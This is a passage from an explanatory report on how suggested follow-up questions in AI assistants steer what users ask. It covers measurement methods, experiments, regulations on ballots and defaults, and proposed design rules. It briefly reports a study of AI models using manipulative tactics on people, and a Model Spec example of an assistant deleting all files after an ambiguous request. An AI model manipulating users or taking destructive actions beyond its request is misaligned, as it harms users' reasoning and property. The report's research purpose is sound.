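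Published capture rates can also be hard to interpret. Perplexity's 40% figure, given earlier as the share of users who click on related questions, has been described in two other ways. Bastian reports in *Perplexity bets on brand-sponsored questions to fund its AI search ambitions* that related questions account for 40% of queries. In an interview with S&P Global (2024), the figure was the share of questions that "have a follow-up question", which might include follow-ups that users typed themselves.

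The share of users who click a suggestion is different from the share of queries that come from clicks. If 100 users each type one question and 40 of them then click one related question, 40% of users have clicked, but clicks make up 29% of queries (40 out of 140).

### One user's variety and everyone's

Suppose four users with job offers each ask about two themes that none of the others raises, so together they cover eight. Then the assistant shows them all the same four buttons, each on a different theme, and every user clicks all four and types nothing. Each user now covers four themes instead of two, but the group covers four instead of eight.

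Researchers have seen a similar pattern in online shopping. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analyzed a randomized experiment with 1.1 million users of a large North American retailer. Recommendations such as "people who bought this also bought" made total sales less varied than they were without recommendations, although individual shoppers' purchases could become more varied. The recommendations helped people explore, but similar people explored the same products. An earlier theoretical paper, *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, had shown that this could happen.

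An experiment on Spotify found the reverse. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), podcast recommendations based on each user's music made individual listening 11.5% less varied and listening across all users 6% more varied. But the comparison group also saw recommendations, for podcasts that were popular with people of similar demographics. Shared recommendations like these lead many people to the same few podcasts. The retailer's experiment had a comparison group with no recommendations. A designer who tests a new menu only against an old one can similarly conclude that it adds variety, even if both menus make users' questions less varied than they would be without a menu.

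To measure both kinds of variety, the designer can calculate entropy for each user and average the results, then calculate it again for all users' questions combined. People who ask more questions tend to cover more themes, so the comparison should use the same number of questions from each user. Even then, the menu may affect which users ask enough questions to be included.

The effect on the group also depends on how many people see the menu. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this, which they apply to stories and scientific hypotheses that people write with AI. For questions, variety can be the chance that two questions picked at random are about different themes. If a share *x* of users see the menu, the variety of all questions is

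D(x) = (1 − x)² D₀ + x² D₁ + 2x(1 − x) D₀₁

D₀ is the chance for two questions from users without the menu, D₁ for two questions from users with it, and D₀₁ for one of each. In the job-offer table, these are 75%, 61% and 75%. If 10% of users see the menu, overall variety falls by 0.14 percentage points, to 74.9%. If everyone sees it, variety falls by 14 points, to 61%, which is a hundred times the drop with ten times as many users.

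A provider that tests a menu on a tenth of its users and measures only the variety of questions across all users will see almost no change. Comparing users who have the menu with those who don't would reveal the difference before the full launch.

Variety can also change over time, particularly if the assistant learns from clicks which questions to suggest. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated this kind of loop with real records of Amazon purchases and music listening. Simulated users followed recommendations some of the time, and the recommender regularly retrained on their choices. At any fixed rate of following recommendations, each user's variety fell over time with every recommender tested. However, users who followed recommendations more often could end the simulation with more varied consumption than those who followed them less.

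The simulated users were programmed so that 80% of the items they considered on their own were either popular or already familiar to them, so real people might not narrow as steadily. The result is still a good reason to keep a small group of users without menus for months and repeat the measurement.

### How many users, and which ones

The number of users depends on the smallest change the designer wants to detect. Suppose 12% of users ask about their partner's work without a menu, and the designer wants to know whether a new menu raises that to 15%. For two groups of equal size, the number of questions needed in each is about

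n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.12 and p₂ is 0.15. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula gives about 2,030 questions per group, or about 6,100 for all three groups.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions from the same user usually aren't. Someone worried about schools may ask about them three times. The usual correction multiplies the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per user and ρ measures how alike one user's questions are. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than questions from different users, and if it is 1, they are all about the same theme.

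With five questions per user and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so each group needs about 3,660 questions from 732 users. Without the correction, the designer would have recruited only 406 users per group. Counting only each user's first question after the reply makes the correction unnecessary but requires about 2,030 users per group. It also gives the cleanest comparison, since each later question depends on earlier replies and menus.

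Many published experiments are much smaller. Sebastian Maier and colleagues calculated that they needed about 78 people per group to detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) on ideas. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a menu trial of that size could reliably detect a rise from 12% only if the rate reached about 30%.

Testing every theme separately also raises the chance of at least one false positive, to about 19% for four independent tests at the 5% level. The designer should choose the main theme before the trial and treat differences in the other themes as tentative until a new trial confirms them.

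Recruited participants may behave differently from real users because they have different goals. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomized trials in which people could use AI for creative writing. People rewarded for originality produced more varied writing as a group than people rewarded for quality alone. Those rewarded for originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text word for word.

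Someone who gets a flat fee to ask three questions about an imaginary job offer has a reason to click the first three suggested questions. A trial with such participants could greatly overstate how far a menu steers people who have a real offer. Paying participants based on how well they do the task would help, but only if the task has a result that can be scored.

### Other ways to find the baseline

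A researcher can ask users to write their next question before the menu appears, then compare it with what they send. This gives a baseline for each person and shows who changed their mind, whereas comparing two groups shows only the net result. Sebastian Maier and colleagues used this design with ideas instead of questions.

The problem is that writing a question down can change it. People have to think of something, including those who would have asked nothing, and they may then stick to it. Randomizing both the writing and the menu makes this effect visible. These invented figures are the share of users who ask whether to accept the job:

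| | No menu | Usual menu |
|---|---|---|
| Did not write a question first | 25% | 5% |
| Wrote a question first | 32% | 20% |

A researcher who studied only the people in the last row, who write something first, would conclude that the menu lowers this question's share by 12 percentage points. For ordinary users, who don't write anything first, the menu lowers it by 20 points. Writing first also raises the share by 7 points when there is no menu. The smaller drop in the last row would fit the finding of Tannenbaum and colleagues that people are harder to steer once they have formed a view.

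A staged launch can replace a randomized trial if a provider releases a menu in some countries before others. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used one in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* to study an AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access to the tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus and colleagues measured how much petitions changed in the first three countries and subtracted the change in Australia over the same period. The average similarity between petitions rose by 0.056, or 23%, from a starting level of 0.24.

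If the share of users who ask whether to accept falls from 25% to 10% in countries where the menu is available and from 25% to 22% in countries where it isn't, the calculation gives an estimated effect of a drop of 12 percentage points (15 − 3). This estimate is right only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups of countries without the menu. Corpus and colleagues checked that the countries had changed in parallel before the launch, but no one can check what would have happened afterwards without it. A provider that releases a menu and a new model together in the same countries can't separate their effects.

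Corpus and colleagues could also measure only the effect of having access to the tool. They estimate that a little over half of the petitions written with access were AI-generated, so the effect on people who used it was probably larger. The effect of access may be more useful to a designer deciding whether to launch a menu, because it includes everyone who ignores the feature.

Outages create another accidental experiment. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages to estimate how relying on it affects students' learning. An outage changes whether students can use the tool, but has little to do with how much they want to. To study a menu this way, a researcher needs an outage that removes only the suggestions, since nobody can ask anything when the whole assistant is down. If the suggestions fail mostly at busy times, the affected users may differ from users at other times. Short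 outages also can't show how people would behave once they got used to having no menu.

Ordinary logs are easier to collect but harder to interpret. People who turn suggestions off probably differ from those who leave them on, and questions from last year may differ because the news or the model has changed. If a person saw menus earlier, even a question they typed themselves may not show what they would have asked without them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) describes the same problem in recommenders, where past recommendations have already influenced the recorded behavior. In its simulations, repeated retraining on such records made users' behavior increasingly alike without making the recommendations more useful to them.

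Amit Sharma and colleagues' method could be applied to an assistant's logs. Suppose a news story makes thousands of people ask about a new visa rule, and one of the buttons under the reply is about finding housing abroad. If the number of people typing questions about housing stays level, the extra clicks on that button are probably due to the menu. The method needs many such surges, and its results apply only to the people who arrive during them.

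The fastest option is to simulate users with language models. The best evidence for using them comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers 909 conversations about math tutoring and document writing. When the simulator had a profile of the user's background and writing style, its ratings of assistants correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings.

Models standing in for users can agree with people on which assistant is better more easily than they can reproduce how often people do something. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) asked models to decide whether to rely on an AI answer after seeing only its beginning, and compared the results with an experiment on people. The most accurate model's rates of reliance were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how the subject of the question changed reliance were off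 by 8.3 points, while assuming the subject made no difference would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an assistant's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. *MirrorBench* (2026) lists other common faults of simulators, including wordiness and losing track of what the user wanted.

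Simulated users are weak evidence of how far real people will follow a menu. The baseline is what a person would ask without the menu, which depends on what they would think of unprompted and whether they are too tired to type it. A simulated user doesn't get tired, and if the same model writes the buttons and plays the user, the buttons may resemble what it would have asked anyway. Simulated users are still useful for testing the software or finding menus that never offer a way to change the subject.

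### Telling helpful steering from harmful

None of these designs shows whether the steering is good for users. To find out, researchers could ask users several weeks later whether there was a question they wish they had asked. Some people regret a job decision whatever the assistant suggested, so the useful figure is the difference in regret between the groups. But people can't easily regret not asking a question that never occurred to them. Showing them a list of what others asked would help, as long as every group gets the same list.

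Task success can be measured more objectively when the task has a known answer. A researcher could give participants a job offer that requires them to repay moving costs if they leave within two years, then count how many discover this with each menu. Studies should measure the result, not just how good the conversation looks. On Change.org, independent raters found petitions created with access to the AI tool better written and more persuasive, but these petitions were no more likely to get ten signatures or a first comment.

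Most decisions like the one about the job offer have no known right answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI model's influence by comparing it with that of informed deliberation. The standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Organizers record the participants' opinions before and after. People who disagree about a policy can still accept this as a fair way for people to change their minds.

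Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six models. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss proposals on topics such as taxes, energy or chatbots, and the rest talked about travel. Across 65 proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction after a chat about the topic as they had in earlier deliberative polls. People who had talked about travel showed no sign of this pattern, so the discussion itself seems to have caused it.

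However, deliberation had brought people's opinions closer together, while the chats left them slightly further apart. The spread of opinions didn't increase significantly more after these chats than after the chats about travel.

*DeliberationBench* measures opinions, but a similar test could work for questions. A researcher could give a group of people with job offers time to think, balanced information, and a chance to talk to others who had accepted or declined such an offer. Their questions would become the standard. In this invented example, the first two menus are those from the earlier table:

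| Theme of the next question | Informed group | No menu | Usual menu | Different menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 20% | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Living costs | 20% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| The move | 15% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Whether to accept | 45% | 25% | 5% | 55% |
| Distance from the informed group | – | 20% | 40% | 10% |

The last row uses the same formula as displacement. Both menus displace 30% of questions compared with no menu, and both reduce entropy, so those measures hardly distinguish them. But even without a menu, users' questions differ from what informed people ask, and the usual menu widens that gap while the different menu narrows it.

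The standard also has weaknesses. Someone has to choose the balanced information, and Hewitt and colleagues admit that no choice is free of bias. Results go out of date as opinions and facts change. An assistant may also influence people better than deliberation would, for example by giving them information the group never had. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls, and suggest investigating large differences one at a time. They are most concerned about differences that benefit the company behind the model.

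A menu that matches the informed group on average can also fail individual users. If 2% of users have a visa problem, a menu that never mentions visas could still score well. The researcher would need to check separately for rare questions whose omission could seriously harm users.

These tests all measure results, but the way a menu influences people can be objectionable in itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around people's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts, and considers it wrong even if it fails. Menus change how options are presented, which the paper treats as a separate kind of influence. A teaser that exaggerates what comes next would be closer to manipulation than a plain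 list of questions.

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, on topics in public policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behavior changed. Likewise, counting the teasers in an assistant's menus can't replace measuring what users ask, because a menu without tricks may steer users more than one with them. The results also differed between topics and countries, so a provider shouldn't assume that a menu found harmless for recipes is also harmless for medical questions.

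## Rules for designing and reviewing a menu

Election officials, competition regulators, privacy authorities and pollsters have written rules for menus, often after a complaint about one. They usually gave their reasons, which helps in judging whether a rule would suit an assistant.

### Rules that govern other menus

Ohio's constitution requires ballots to give each candidate's name "reasonably equal position by rotation or other comparable methods". In *Gould v. Grubb* (1975), the California Supreme Court objected to Santa Monica's practice of listing sitting council members first. The judges accepted that the top place brings extra votes and found no good reason to give those votes to people already in office. They also objected to a fixed alphabetical order, and since that year California has drawn the order of the letters by lot. An assistant that ranks follow-ups by clicks without correcting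 for position makes a similar mistake, because it favors suggestions that got extra clicks from already being at the top.

Random order also became a requirement for a menu of web browsers. The European Commission objected that supplying Internet Explorer with Windows gave Microsoft's browser an unfair advantage over rivals. In December 2009 Microsoft made a binding commitment to show European users a choice screen with the leading browsers in random order. Soon after the launch, the software engineer Rob Weir found that the shuffle was faulty and, in his test, put Internet Explorer in the last of the five main places about half the time. Microsoft corrected the code. In 2013 the Commission fined the company €561 million because a Windows update had left out the screen for more than a year.

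European law also limits pre-ticked boxes. The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, reads: "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent." In the best-known case, a company called Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry form had a pre-ticked box allowing tracking cookies. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people who left the tick in place had not consented. Nobody could tell afterwards whether they had agreed, skipped the text or never seen the box. Likewise, when ChatGPT pre-selects a budget and a shopper submits it, nobody can tell whether the shopper agreed with it or overlooked it.

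Similarly, Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive requires sellers to get a buyer's express consent for any charge beyond the main price. If a seller relies instead on "default options which the consumer is required to reject", the buyer can have the extra payment back. In January 2022, France's data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites let people accept cookies with one click but required several to refuse them.

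These European rules cover consent and payments, so they probably don't apply to a pre-ticked budget or running surface. They matter more once an assistant can buy things. If it pre-ticked an extended warranty and the user didn't notice, Article 22 would entitle an EU consumer to a refund.

Pollsters' rules for lists of answers come from professional practice, not law. They sometimes build a list from a pilot study with open questions, partly to find issues they hadn't thought of. Pew Research Center says a list should cover all reasonable answers without overlaps, and it generally avoids questions that let people tick everything that applies. Its 2019 study found that people answer more accurately when they have to respond to each item separately. That is a reason for caution about the version of Google's AI Mode that accepts several answers at once, although answering each item separately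 would take longer.

### What the guidance for assistants covers

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

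OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of the Spec's five values is now human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should ask for clarification as needed, cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

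In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says, using the example of an angry email, that the model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but should not treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have already made. This rule also applies well to menus. A form with "$100 to $150" already ticked comes close to breaking it, as do three buttons that all assume the user will take the job.

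KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired most of the Spec's detailed style rules so that style can depend more on what users prefer. The Spec is a statement of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

Anthropic leaves more to the model, and its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. It instructs Claude to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and to avoid assuming too much about what users "really" want or encouraging excessive engagement. Anthropic's developer documentation, which is more concrete, describes a tool that lets Claude ask one to four questions, each with two to four options, and recommends that developers add an "Other" choice where users can type their own answer. An agent that uses this tool has to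 propose answers, as Google's Antigravity does.

*Follow-up questions* (2025), part of Amazon's Cloudscape Design System, deals with menus most directly. It is written for people who build software on Amazon's cloud service. It recommends asking first when a decision has a large impact or the system is unsure, and otherwise answering first and refining afterwards. It also recommends letting users proceed, skip or exit at every step and keeping the message box always available. Finally, it advises asking no more than five questions per task and never asking for something the user has already provided.

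Amazon's designers changed their advice on open questions. An earlier version of their Cloudscape Design System page recommended free text for finding out what a user wants, with the example "What's your main goal?" In the current version, they recommend ready-made choices, one question at a time, and advise against requiring free text where a list could capture the same information more efficiently. A list probably can do that when someone is choosing between two known cloud services, but when someone has a vague worry about a job, it captures different information than free text would, as the survey experiments showed.

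Cloudscape's page has no advice on the order of options, pre-selected answers, paid suggestions or options that share an assumption. The principles from OpenAI and Anthropic are relevant to some of these points, but a designer has to work out how to apply them. They are also written for the model, while other software may decide how many buttons appear and which are sponsored.

### What extra effort costs

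Cloudscape's designers want to save users effort, whereas several rules that would reduce steering ask for more of it. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested what happens when a chatbot deliberately makes people work. Twenty-four people wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote once with an ordinary chatbot, once alone and once with each of six more demanding designs:

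- People had to write at least 20 words, and the reply was at most about half as long as what they wrote.
- People had to draft their own answer before the model replied.
- The reply was visible only while people held down four keys.
- The reply was visible for 15 seconds at a time.
- The model replied with one sentence per turn.
- The model replied only with questions.

All six designs increased people's workload. A paragraph took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, about 6.1 with the model that only asked questions, and about 6.6 with the 20-word minimum. All six designs also took longer than writing without AI.

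Compared with the ordinary chatbot, every design made people feel that the text was more their own, and most helped them remember more of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall rose from 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot to 0.78 with the model that only asked questions. But people who wrote alone scored 0.88, felt the strongest ownership and finished sooner, so anyone who wanted those benefits could have got them by writing without a chatbot.

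Requiring a draft first is the closest of these designs to asking for the user's own words before showing a menu. It raised frustration the least, with an increase less than a third as large as the 20-word minimum's. Several participants liked being asked what they thought, but the design didn't improve their memory of the text. Some participants cheated on the 20-word minimum, one by padding requests with strings of repeated letters and another by pasting in text the model had already written. A third complained about having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words".

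Chen and Gero didn't test menus, their sample was small, and writing a short essay on a set topic differs from making a decision about one's own job. Even so, a designer should expect any required step to annoy some users and to produce meaningless answers from others, so it is safer to invite users to make the effort than to require it.

### Seven candidate rules

The rules below follow from the evidence on surveys, ballots and assistants. No experiment on an assistant seems to have tested any of them in full:

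| Rule | Closest test on an assistant |
|---|---|
| Invite the user's own words before showing options | Chen and Gero's required draft, without a menu |
| Include an option that questions the premise | None |
| Make skipping easy | None |
| Leave contestable answers unticked | None; Ptacek counted ticks but didn't observe shoppers |
| Rotate options that have no natural order | Salvi and colleagues put sponsored books first, but didn't test rotation as a remedy |
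| Keep paid suggestions out, or apart | Salvi and colleagues tested labels, not separation |
| Offer nothing when nothing is needed | Several comparisons with and without a menu, but none of a system that decides case by case |

Inviting users to write in their own words first should help because people are harder to steer once they have formed a view, as Tannenbaum and colleagues found with menu layouts. What users write can also help the assistant offer better options later. However, this requires typing, which many survey respondents avoid by leaving open questions blank. The rule is hardest to justify for users who don't know what to ask, like those in Xie and Qi's experiment who couldn't think what to say to the chat panel. The options should therefore stay one tap away, behind a link such as "Show me some questions", although some of the people who need ideas won't tap it.

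The second rule is that when a menu assumes something the user hasn't decided, at least one option should leave that decision open. If three buttons all assume the user will accept a job, for example, at least one should instead be about whether to accept it. The evidence is indirect and comes from surveys, where people tend to overlook what a list leaves out. The new option displaces another and may seem patronizing to someone who has already decided.

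A button that questions the user's premise can also do harm. If a user asks what to pack because they are leaving a violent partner, a button that reads "Should I go at all?" would be a serious mistake. The rule should therefore cover only premises that the user's own message leaves open. If the user wrongly believes that their employer has to pay for the move, the reply should correct that rather than leave it to a button. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention new guidance on false and unsupported premises in August 2026.

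The wording of such an option also matters. In January 2003, Pew asked Americans whether they favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68% said yes. When Pew added to the question that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% said yes. The option "Should I really uproot my life for this?" would steer users in a similar way, whereas users who choose "How does the offer compare with staying?" are asking about both sides.

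Skipping a question should take no more effort than answering it, which is the standard the French authority applied to cookies. A skip button lets people with no opinion move on without choosing an answer, but it leaves the assistant with less information. The assistant should treat a skipped question as unanswered and state any guess it has to make in its reply. The main objection is that people may skip questions that protect them, such as whether a painkiller is for a child. In those cases, the assistant can still give general information but withhold a specific dose until the person answers.

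Leaving contestable answers unticked requires a tap from each user. In an invented example, a form's pre-ticked answer is right for 800 of 1,000 people, who each save a tap. If half of the other 200 don't notice the tick, 100 people submit an answer they didn't mean. They will soon notice a wrong games console, but perhaps never a wrong budget. Blank forms may lead more people to give up, but if many do, it may be better to ask fewer questions than to tick answers in advance.

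Rotating unordered options prevents an assistant from putting the most useful one first for everyone, so a designer might reasonably exempt technical recommendations. A designer who does rotate options should check that the shuffle works, since Microsoft's didn't. One common mistake is to go through the list and swap each option with one picked at random from the whole list. With three options, this can happen in 27 equally likely ways, which can't be divided evenly among the six possible orders. The option written second comes first 37% of the time, and the option written third only 30%. A designer can easily detect the fault by counting how often each option comes first. In 6,000 displays, each count should be about 2,000, give or take 73, but the faulty shuffle would produce counts of around 2,000, 2,220 and 1,780.

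Excluding all paid suggestions is the simplest rule to check, and Perplexity eventually chose to do so. The provider loses revenue, which may mean higher prices or a worse free version. A provider could also argue that some sponsored suggestions are useful, or that a ban would push advertisers to influence the answers themselves in less visible ways.

If a provider sells suggestions, it should at least separate them from the ordinary ones, since labels have done little in the experiments so far. The assistant can write its ordinary menu before the advertising software runs, show all of it, and put the paid suggestion in a separate place below. The paid suggestion could still attract clicks, but one like "Plan the move" couldn't push a question about the user's family off the screen.

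The last rule is to offer nothing when nothing is needed. Poor clarifying questions appear to be worse than none, and a user who has received a complete answer to a precise question may not want three suggested follow-ups. Many systems can't follow this rule because their software requires a fixed number of suggestions. Changing "write three questions" to "write up to three, or none" would fix this. However, some users don't know what they could ask, and an empty menu won't help them. A model may also be bad at deciding when to offer nothing, so a provider should review a sample of the empty menus as well as the full ones.

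Closing offers need extra scrutiny because users can answer most of them with "yes". Pollsters avoid asking people whether they agree with a single statement, since some people, especially those with less education or information, tend to agree with whatever they hear. Pew instead offers a choice between alternatives. An assistant could likewise replace "Would you like me to draft an acceptance?" with "I can draft a reply that accepts, declines or asks for more time." It can leave out the offer if the user hasn't mentioned replying to the employer.

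### The job-offer menu, rewritten

Under these rules, the assistant would still answer the user's question about the job offer before asking anything. The answer should cover anything important that the three original buttons left out, such as whether to go at all and how easily the user could come back.

Below the answer, one line would replace the buttons: "What matters most to you here? Write it in your own words, or see some questions." Tapping "see some questions" would show four options in random order:

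| New option | What it changes |
|---|---|
| "How does the offer compare with staying where I am?" | Replaces "Compare living costs", which covered one part of the comparison |
| "How would this affect the people close to me?" | Adds family without assuming that the user has a partner |
| "What could I ask the employer for?" | Replaces "How do I negotiate the salary?" and could include more time to decide |
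| "If I accept, how do I plan the move?" | Replaces "Plan the move" and makes the assumption visible |

The menu leaves out two obvious questions. "What would my partner do there?" fits only users who have mentioned a partner. "What would I give up by leaving?" covers losses but not gains, so on its own it would tilt the menu toward staying, much as the original buttons tilted it toward going.

If the user next writes "I've accepted, and I start in March", the assistant has to drop the question about staying, and "Plan the move" becomes a reasonable suggestion. If the user instead asks what a fair relocation allowance is, the assistant can answer without showing a menu.

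The new version is slower for users who had already decided to go and wanted help with the move, because they have to type a few words or tap twice instead of once. Whether the extra effort is justified depends on how many undecided users go on to ask something they would otherwise have missed. Measuring that requires an experiment with a no-menu group.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can apply most of these checks to a sample of real conversations, without access to the model:

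- Could the assistant have answered first, or stated an assumption, instead of asking?
- Do all the options assume something the user hasn't said?
- Can users type their own answer at any point, and does skipping take no more effort than answering?
- Does every ticked answer come from the user's own words, or from a fact they can easily correct?
- Over many displays, does each unordered option come first equally often?
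- Has anyone paid for an option, and did it push out another one?
- Does the closing offer name alternatives, or does it only invite a "yes"?
- Does the menu ever stay empty?
- Has the provider compared users' questions with those of a group that saw no menu?
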